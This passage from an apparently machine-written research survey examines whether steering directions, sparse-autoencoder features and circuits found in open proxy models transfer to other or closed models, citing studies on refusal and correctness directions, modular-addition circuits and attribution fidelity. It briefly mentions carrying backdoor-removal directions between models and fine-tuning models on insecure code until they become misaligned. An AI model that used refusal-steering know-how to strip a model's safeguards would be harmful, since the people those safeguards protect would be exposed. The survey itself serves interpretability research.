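$$M=A\,X^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Let $v_1,v_2,\dots$ be the principal components of the proxy's representations of the map's texts, and let $s_j$ be the sum of the squared positions of those texts along $v_j$. This is the strength of the data in that direction. The matrices after $A$ multiply $v_j$ by $s_j/(s_j+\lambda)$. If the proxy's tool is $\delta=\sum_j a_jv_j$, the carried tool is therefore

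$$M\delta=\sum_j a_j\,\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\,Av_j,$$

whereas the native tool is $A\delta=\sum_j a_jAv_j$. The map carries a component almost unchanged if the texts vary a lot along it, and loses it completely if they do not vary along it at all. The coverage score measures how much of the tool's length survives this weighting:

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j a_j^2\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

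Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose a tool has components 0.8 along $v_1$ and 0.6 along $v_2$. Suppose also that ordinary questions vary strongly along $v_1$ ($s_1=9$) but little along $v_2$ ($s_2=0.25$). The weights are then 0.9 and 0.2, so the components become 0.72 and 0.12. Coverage is 0.73. If $A$ preserves angles, the carried direction is 27 degrees from the native one.

Adding 16 harmful prompts at $+0.5$ along $v_2$ and 16 harmless prompts at $-0.5$ increases $s_2$ by $32\times0.5^2=8$, which raises the weight on $v_2$ from 0.2 to 0.89. Coverage is then 0.90, and the carried direction is less than one degree from the native one. Adding thousands more ordinary questions that do not vary along $v_2$ would not have had this effect.

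Armstrong and colleagues proved a general bound. If $\theta$ is the angle between the expected carried tool and the expected native one, then

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert A\delta\rVert}.$$

The square root comes from the part of the tool that the map loses. The number $\kappa$ is at least 1, and is large if $A$ shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the example, with $\kappa=1$ and a coverage of 0.73, the bound allows an angle of up to 43 degrees.

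Adding task prompts to the ordinary questions raised average coverage from 0.88 to 0.995 for refusal and from 0.58 to 0.83 for ARC. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. In more than 16,000 runs with the three tools, the rank correlation between coverage and performance ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the tool and dataset.

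The ARC result shows that fitting a map on questions from a dataset may not cover the inputs a direction operates on. The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the effect, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction operates on a question followed by a possible answer, but the texts used to fit the map contained only the questions.

Coverage also helps to explain why maps fail outside the domain on which researchers fitted them. The usual measure of fit is

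$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the map's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the target's representations in the test domain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting that average. Maps fitted on one domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new texts from the same domain and −1.94 on the other eight. The second figure means that their squared error was almost three times that of always predicting the test domain's average.

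If a map's training texts do not vary along the directions that separate two domains, the map can't predict how far apart the domains are. In the extreme case, it would predict the training domain's average for every text. If the two domains' averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart in the target, and the test domain's variance is $V$, then $R^2=-\Delta^2/V$. An $R^2$ of −1.94 would require $\Delta^2$ to be only about twice $V$.

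A single map fitted on all nine domains had an average $R^2$ of 0.47, almost as good as the specialised maps. But maps fitted on eight domains had an $R^2$ of −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting a map on varied texts does not guarantee that it will work on a new kind of text.

Coverage does not predict which proxy will work best for a given target. With ordinary questions alone, its correlation with refusal recovery across proxy-target pairs was −0.05. To choose a proxy, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with ones mapped from each proxy and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the proxy that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

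### Conflicting results from other experiments

Some earlier studies also carried steering directions between models successfully. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that directions from smaller models could control larger ones after a linear transformation. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to carry directions that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. It fitted the maps on data from the task itself, which should give good coverage.

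In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) reached a more negative conclusion. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Each model's direction was its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average activation before. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions carried from another model through ridge maps reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve ordered pairs of models and had almost no effect in the other six.

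In all six successful pairs, however, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction. Without random controls, these pairs would have counted as successful transfers.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Armstrong and colleagues found almost no effect from random directions. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, which can cover only a small part of a space with more than a thousand dimensions, and used the final layer instead of a middle one. The steering strength may also have differed. Random directions as long as a native direction had almost no effect in three of Syed's four models, so the carried directions were probably longer than the native ones. Armstrong and colleagues gave all directions the same length within each target. The behaviours also differed. Many kinds of disruption might stop a model from inserting code, but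 few would make it refuse a harmless request.

Agarwal (2026) tested concept directions on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports the win rate, or how often steering had the intended effect at the best strength for each pair. Win rates were 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between carried and native directions was not statistically significant ($p=0.14$). The native directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so the carried ones had little effect to reproduce.

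Agarwal also found that transfer became less reliable in models with fewer than about 1.7 billion parameters. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, however, the two targets below that size recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect when the map included task prompts. Directions can therefore transfer to small models, at least for refusal.

The evidence for larger models is more encouraging. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that shortens the written reasoning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 30%. When fitted maps carried the direction to three larger models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, it shortened their reasoning by 30% to 35%. Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened the reasoning by 4% to 7%, so the maps alone do not explain the effect. The larger models answered nearly all the test questions correctly without steering, so the questions were too easy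 to show whether the shorter reasoning is as good.

### Why probes seem to transfer better than steering directions

In Syed's experiment, the direction from Llama could distinguish the fine-tuned Qwen from the original with 75% accuracy, but subtracting it did not change how often Qwen inserted code. Sadeghi and Becker systematically compared probing and steering in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted maps between the models on neutral Wikipedia text, then transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment, using one rule for probes and another for steering directions.

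A probe's score here is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' advantage over chance. Carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. For a third concept, whether the model knows the answer to a question, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering directions kept 30% to 79%.

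The difference is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for deciding whether two models share a concept for probing, for steering, or for both, and by those thresholds, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The native probes were also almost perfect, which makes a moderate loss look small. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' performance, and steering directions did worse than carried probes in nine of the twelve comparisons.

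Poor coverage of the relevant concepts may account for some of the loss in steering. The maps had an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues lost about half of the refusal effect when they used only ordinary questions, and recovered it by adding relevant prompts. Sadeghi and Becker did not try adding such prompts, so their results do not establish that models differ more in how they use a concept than in how they represent it.

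### What this means for closed models

A researcher who has only an API cannot fit any of these maps, because the matrix $Y$ consists of the target's activations. Checking whether a carried direction works also requires access to those activations, since steering changes them directly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone with this access can look for the direction in the target itself. Carrying a direction over can still reduce the number of labels needed.

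These experiments are therefore evidence about a closed target only by analogy. Armstrong and colleagues found corresponding directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment in nearly every open model they tested, which makes it more likely that a closed model has them too. The experiments do not show where those directions lie in the closed model or how strongly it would respond to them. Even among open models, recovery with ordinary questions alone varied widely between targets, and the researchers could measure it only by steering each target.

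## Whether the same features and circuits recur across models

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and circuits were the same in every model, a researcher could work them out once in a proxy and reuse them for the target. Many features recur in the small open models that researchers have compared, but circuits match less well. Much of the measured disagreement also appears when researchers analyse a single model twice, so differences between models can't be the cause of that part.

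### Matching features by when they activate

Like neurons and attention heads, features in different models can't be matched by their index numbers. Researchers usually run the same text through both models, record how strongly each feature activates at every token, and pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most with its own.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with individual neurons, using 100 million tokens and five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so even an unusual neuron will correlate with something by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons:

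$$e_i=\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(v_i,v_j)-\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(v_i,\tilde v_j).$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activations of neurons in the two models, and $\tilde v_j$ is one of the rotated combinations. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if this excess, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. Only 1.2% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 small passed. These neurons were usually easy to interpret. For example, some responded to medical text and others to the token after a comma.

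Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to match across models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead paired SAE features from models with the same tokenizer. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top tokens in common, and kept only one-to-one matches, which left 10% to 30% of the pairs. They then compared how the two models arranged these features' directions. For middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, similarity was 0.70 by SVCCA, against 0.009 for random pairings, but only 0.195 by RSA. The filtering had raised the scores considerably, so the 0.70 describes the best-matched features rather than the whole dictionary.

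### Why two dictionaries for the same model disagree

The pairs that Lan and colleagues discarded might include features that only one of the models has. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found large mismatches even between SAEs trained on the same model's activations, in the same order, with only the random seed changed. Because both SAEs described the same model, they could compare feature directions without a map between models. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one-to-one and maximize the average cosine similarity.

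An SAE has two directions for each feature, one that detects it and one that writes it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single feature in the other SAE. By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with 32,768 features each shared 42% of their features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

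Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would activate. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the other SAE might have wrongly concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

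This can happen for a geometric reason. Suppose a model represents the months of the year as a circle in a plane. Lan and colleagues note that researchers have found such circles in several models. Three features in that plane, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct any point exactly, because every point is a sum of non-negative amounts of two of them. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second set that works equally well, but each feature in it is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the first set, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If one SAE learns the first set and another learns the second, they share no features by the 0.7 threshold, even though they describe the same plane.

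Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the eighty, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs.

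They also trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable features still spanned much the same subspace in every run. Each also mattered less than a stable feature, since removing four times as many unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. The experiments make it plausible that many unstable features arise from a choice between equally good sets of directions, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all of them do.

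The design of the SAE also affects how many features recur across seeds. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of features were stable across seeds with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$ and almost none with $k=256$. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, an older design, which penalises total activation instead, left fewer than 1% of features unstable, but it explained 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with $k=64$. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

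Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same random seed, so matches between these SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

Before concluding that a target lacks one of the proxy's features, a researcher should check whether a second SAE trained on the proxy also finds that feature. A convincing description of the feature is not a substitute for this check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatically written descriptions of the features could score well even though few of the features were stable.

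### One dictionary for four models

If many dictionaries describe a model about equally well, one of them may suit several models at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text where a token ended in all four models and used the activations at those points.

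Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of feature strengths $a_m$, and its own decoder, which turns them back. In half of the training steps, the SAE keeps the 128 features with the largest values in

$$\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of each list stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. In the other half, one randomly chosen model determines the 128 features, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. Training requires each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's feature strengths and from those of the other three.

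When each model selected its own features, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately. At a typical position in the text, all four models had 59 of their 128 features in common. The median correlation between two models' activations of the same feature was just under 0.8, which is 1.8 times the median for the best matches between separate SAEs.

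Some of this agreement comes from the training objective. In a smaller version of the experiment, dropping the requirement to reconstruct one model from another reduced the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The full experiment is good evidence that one list of features can describe all four models with little loss, but weaker evidence that each model is built from those features, because an SAE trained on one model alone might learn a different list.

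A common list of features can still save a lot of work if its labels apply across models. Ognev and colleagues had four descriptions written for each of 90 features, each based on a single model's strongest activations. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the features. The researchers also attached new models to the finished dictionary by training only an encoder and a decoder for each, which left the existing labels in place.

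Ognev and colleagues examined the features that only one of the four models seemed to use and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, truly responded in one model alone. This figure probably underestimates how much is specific to each model, because the training favours features that help to reconstruct all four.

### What matched features do when researchers inject them

Ognev and colleagues tested whether matched features also affect the output in the same way, using 280 candidates, of which 250 responded to context and 30 to particular tokens. They added each feature's direction to each model's activations, at four times its typical strong value, and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched features and 0.00 for unmatched ones.

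The figure of 0.19 is a low estimate in one respect, because the same concept can appear as different tokens. For example, a feature for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and its Chinese equivalent in Qwen. But the figure may be too high for a typical feature, because the researchers chose the 250 contextual features partly for their high correlation between models.

They then steered all four models with 12 of the labelled features and had language models judge whether the concept appeared in the resulting text. The clearest cases were these:

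| Feature | Models it steered |
|---|---|
| Geological strata, text in capital letters | All four |
| Religious discourse, war reporting, nutrition | Three |
| Month names, large quantifiers, years in citations | None |

At a feature's natural strength, the share of texts containing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and the texts stayed about as coherent as before. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the texts were visibly less coherent. Random features of the same size changed the share by at most 4 points.

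The features in the last row failed in every model at every strength. They detect a token the model has just read, and Ognev and colleagues point out that such a feature doesn't necessarily make the model write that token. Whether a feature can steer therefore seems to depend more on the kind of feature than on the model.

A feature's effects were less consistent across models than its meaning. Scores for how well a label fitted a feature's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for whether intervening on the feature had the labelled effect correlated at 0.37 to 0.46. Ognev and colleagues conclude that models share features more fully than they share the computations that use them.

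### Clock and pizza: two circuits for one task

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out a network's whole method. It is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours and found two different algorithms.

Both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle, at

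$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where $k$ is a whole number. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs and combines the products, using identities such as

$$\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b).$$

This adds the two angles. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

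In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of the line depends only on the sum. The network works out which line it is, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires only absolute values, which the network's ReLU layers compute easily. The score for $c$ becomes

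$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network was 32.8% accurate when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% accurate when they kept three.

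The clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, while the pizza network had constant attention, which can't. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the algorithm the networks tended to learn changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

The two networks do the same task and arrange the numbers in the same circles, so comparing their answers or the geometry of their inputs would not reveal that they compute the sum differently. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs, as it did in the pizza network. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

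### One task in three language models

Language models are too complicated for such a complete account, so researchers usually look for the components that matter most. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE activates only part of its weights at a time. One task was to continue sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". All three models rated the correct name (here, Anna) above the repeated one (Tom) in at least 99.6% of cases.

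Xu grouped attention heads by the tokens they attend to and ablated each group by replacing its outputs with their average. The table gives each model's accuracy and the change in percentage points after each ablation.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that continue repeated sequences | −1 | −3 | −1 |
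| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. The 17-point drop in OLMo is uncertain, because ablating random heads in the same layers caused an average drop of about 10 points. Xu also tested three other tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling who lives in which city. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model had both the same most important group and a similar effect.

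This finding is weaker than it sounds, because it requires both the group and the size of the effect to match. Heads that attend to the previous token mattered most for three of OLMoE's four tasks and for Pythia's task with names.

Ablating one group of heads at a time can also hide what models have in common. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attend to the correct name seemed to help. But ablating both these heads and those that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy to 37.6% and lowered the log-odds of the correct name against the repeated one from 4.00 to −0.47. Xu infers that Pythia has two partly redundant routes to the answer.

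In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the same log-odds from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contribute in all three models, though comparing accuracy alone would not show this. OLMoE's accuracy was already low before the ablation because it often predicted a word that was not a name.

### Several circuits in a single model

Even one model may not have a single circuit for a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on the other versions. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains after ablating everything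 outside the circuit.

In 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, each version's circuit worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit did. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in 7 pairs in neither. One task, recalling which object was in which box, accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals depend heavily on it. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For the task of completing repeated sequences, circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

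A circuit can also have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit derived from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, because it combined parts of both circuits. Researchers who use different mixtures of prompts could therefore find different circuits in the same model.

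Different methods can also find different circuits in the same model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two standard methods to the same tasks in five models. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

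Much of that second figure comes from general-purpose components. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, ablating one task's circuit harmed performance on another task about as much as ablating the other task's own circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but typically only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example belonged to the task's common circuit. A large overlap between a proxy's circuit and a target's might therefore mean only that both models have components they use for almost everything.

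### What "the same circuit" means

Components in different models don't correspond one to one, so whether two circuits are the same depends on how they are described. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish circuits whose individual components do the same job from circuits with the same outputs, information or steps. Xu found heads that attend to the correct name in both Pythia and OLMoE, but ablating them alone slightly improved Pythia's performance and lowered OLMoE's by 18 points. A matching attention pattern therefore doesn't show that two heads do the same job, but it is a reason to test whether ablating them has the same effect.

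Whether two networks follow the same steps depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number or so. Combining groups with different intervals narrows the possibilities to one answer.

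*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes geometrically what the networks have in common. Each of the two inputs lies on a circle, so together they define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. The networks approximate a map from the torus to a circle that takes the angles $u$ and $v$ to $u+v$.

A more general description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. The map from torus to circle nearly restates modular addition, so we would expect any network that adds correctly to approximate it in some form. The difference between clock and pizza, by contrast, has testable consequences. When Zhong and colleagues left each network a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs a certain distance apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Someone who had studied only a clock network could have described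 the pizza network correctly in general terms without foreseeing those errors.

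## Testing an open model's explanations against a closed model

Matching features or circuits requires activations from both models. If a closed model returns log-probabilities, a researcher can still test the narrower claim that an open proxy and the closed target rely on the same parts of a prompt. The researcher deletes a sentence from the prompt, measures how much each model's answer shifts, and compares the shifts. Chlenski and colleagues did this with eleven models and found moderate agreement between models about sentences but little about single words. The open models' attention patterns were almost useless for predicting which way a sentence shifted another model's answer.

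### Log-odds as a view of the last layer

Suppose a model reads a passage and must answer a question about it with "true" or "false". As in the proof about identical outputs, the log-odds depend only on the model's last representation of the prompt, $f(x)$, and its stored vectors for the two tokens, $g(\text{true})$ and $g(\text{false})$:

$$\ell(x)=\log p(\text{true}\mid x)-\log p(\text{false}\mid x)=f(x)^\top v,\qquad v=g(\text{true})-g(\text{false}).$$

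An API user who knows neither $f(x)$ nor $v$ can therefore measure how far the representation lies along the direction $v$. This is only one number, whereas the representation has thousands of entries, and even a close match on every token's probability would not guarantee similar representations. The equation is slightly idealised, because Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE".

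Now delete sentence $i$ and call the shortened prompt $x_{-i}$. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in the log-odds:

$$a_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x_{-i})=\Delta_i^\top v=\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i}).$$

A positive attribution means the sentence pushed the model towards "true". Its size depends on how far the deletion moves the representation, $\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$, and on how well that movement aligns with the readout direction, $\cos\theta_i$. The length of $v$ is the same for every sentence.

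Deleting a sentence can move two models' representations equally far but change their log-odds in opposite directions. Suppose models A and B both have two-dimensional representations, with $v=(1,0)$, and both represent the full prompt as $(5,2)$. Their log-odds are 5, so both answer "true". Deleting a sentence moves A to $(1,-1)$ and B to $(8,-2)$. The differences, $\Delta_A=(4,3)$ and $\Delta_B=(-3,4)$, both have length 5, but their cosines with $v$ are 0.8 and −0.6, so the attributions are 4 and −3. The sentence was evidence for "true" in A and against it in B. Both models still answer "true" after the deletion, so the difference is visible in their log-probabilities but not in their answers.

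### How the study measured agreement

Chlenski and colleagues call the agreement between two models "fidelity" and distinguish four kinds. Each is a squared correlation, $r^2$, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Fidelity | What it correlates | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution | Their attributions for the same deletions | Log-probabilities from both |
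| Mechanistic | The same internal quantity in both models, such as attention | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | An internal quantity in the proxy and attributions in the target | The proxy's internals and the target's log-probabilities |

Cross-level fidelity matters most for proxies because it is the only one of the four that tests an open model's internals against a closed model.

The eleven models came from four families. The open ones were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llamas, which the researchers ran through hosted services and counted as closed. This gives 55 pairs, ten of them between open models.

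The main dataset was BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. The researchers deleted each sentence of every prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question. The other three datasets were ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (which of two options fills a blank) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). For questions with three or four possible answers, the researchers compared the log-odds of every pair of answers, using a generalisation of $r^2$ equivalent to linear CKA.

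### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was 0.718. The other medians depended on what the researchers deleted.

| Quantity compared on BoolQ | Any sentence | Passage sentences only | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, all pairs | 0.451 | 0.404 | 0.168 |
| Average attention, open pairs | 0.904 | – | 0.801 |
| Distance moved, open pairs | 0.843 | 0.599 | 0.538 |
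| Alignment with the readout, open pairs | 0.201 | 0.137 | 0.019 |
| An open model's attention against another model's attributions | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

Chlenski and colleagues conclude that when models give the same answer, their attributions often differ. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all datasets. Both fidelities were lower for pairs of one open and one closed model, the case relevant here, at 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

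Random variation explains almost none of the disagreement. Hosted models do not return exactly the same numbers each time, and attributions from two runs of the same GPT model correlated at about 0.95. This limits the $r^2$ between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 0.913, the lowest limit for any pair, but the typical score was only half of that.

Some of the agreement between models does not depend on the sentences' content. To estimate how much, the researchers grouped prompts that had the same correct answer and the same answer from each model, then shuffled one model's attributions within each group among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt. An $r^2$ of 0.175 remained, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. Among passage sentences, the same shuffle left only 0.017, so 0.404 is the cleaner estimate of how far models agree about evidence.

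Random variation between runs does not easily explain the result for single words. Open models have no such variation, yet their agreement fell just as steeply, from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. Perhaps a single word seldom changes the meaning of a passage much, so most of the effect comes from each model's quirks. Whatever the cause, a proxy's map of important words is poor evidence about a closed model.

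Chlenski and colleagues also tried rewriting the instructions instead of deleting text. They tried ten alternative system prompts on 400 ANLI problems and measured how much each one shifted every model's log-odds. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the new prompts, but the $r^2$ between their shifts was only 0.095. Even two models from the same developer may respond differently to a change of wording.

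### Holding the answer fixed

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is less meaningful than it looks, because some BoolQ questions have the answer "true" and others "false". Any two competent models will have positive log-odds on most of the "true" questions and negative log-odds on most of the "false" ones, which by itself produces a high correlation.

Suppose two models' log-odds average $+3$ on true questions and $-3$ on false ones, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' variations are unrelated. The covariance between the models is then $3^2=9$, and the variance of each is $9+1=10$. The correlation is 0.9 and $r^2$ is 0.81, although the models' log-odds are related only through the answers. Attributions largely avoid this inflated correlation because they are differences between the log-odds for the full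 and shortened prompts, so whatever the two have in common cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore recomputed both figures for questions with the same correct answer.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
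| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

With the answer fixed, the gap narrows or disappears. When both models are also right, it reverses, and models agree more about which sentences matter than about how confident to be. (The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat, because keeping only correct answers removes much of the variation in log-odds and so tends to lower their correlation.)

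This weakens the claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons, at least when that claim is a comparison of two numbers. But a proxy's attributions still account for less than half of the variance in a typical closed model's attributions.

Prediction fidelity also remains useful for choosing a proxy. It ranked the 55 pairs in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity did (rank correlation 0.94). The smallest Qwen, which agreed poorly with every other model, appears in ten of the pairs and may have raised the correlation. Still, comparing candidates on log-odds first makes sense, because it takes one query per prompt, while computing attributions takes an additional query for every sentence.

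### What the proxy's internals add

The open models distributed their attention over a prompt in almost the same way, but this did not help predict attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because the signals that require access to a model's internals were the most stable across models but the least informative about what drives the answer.

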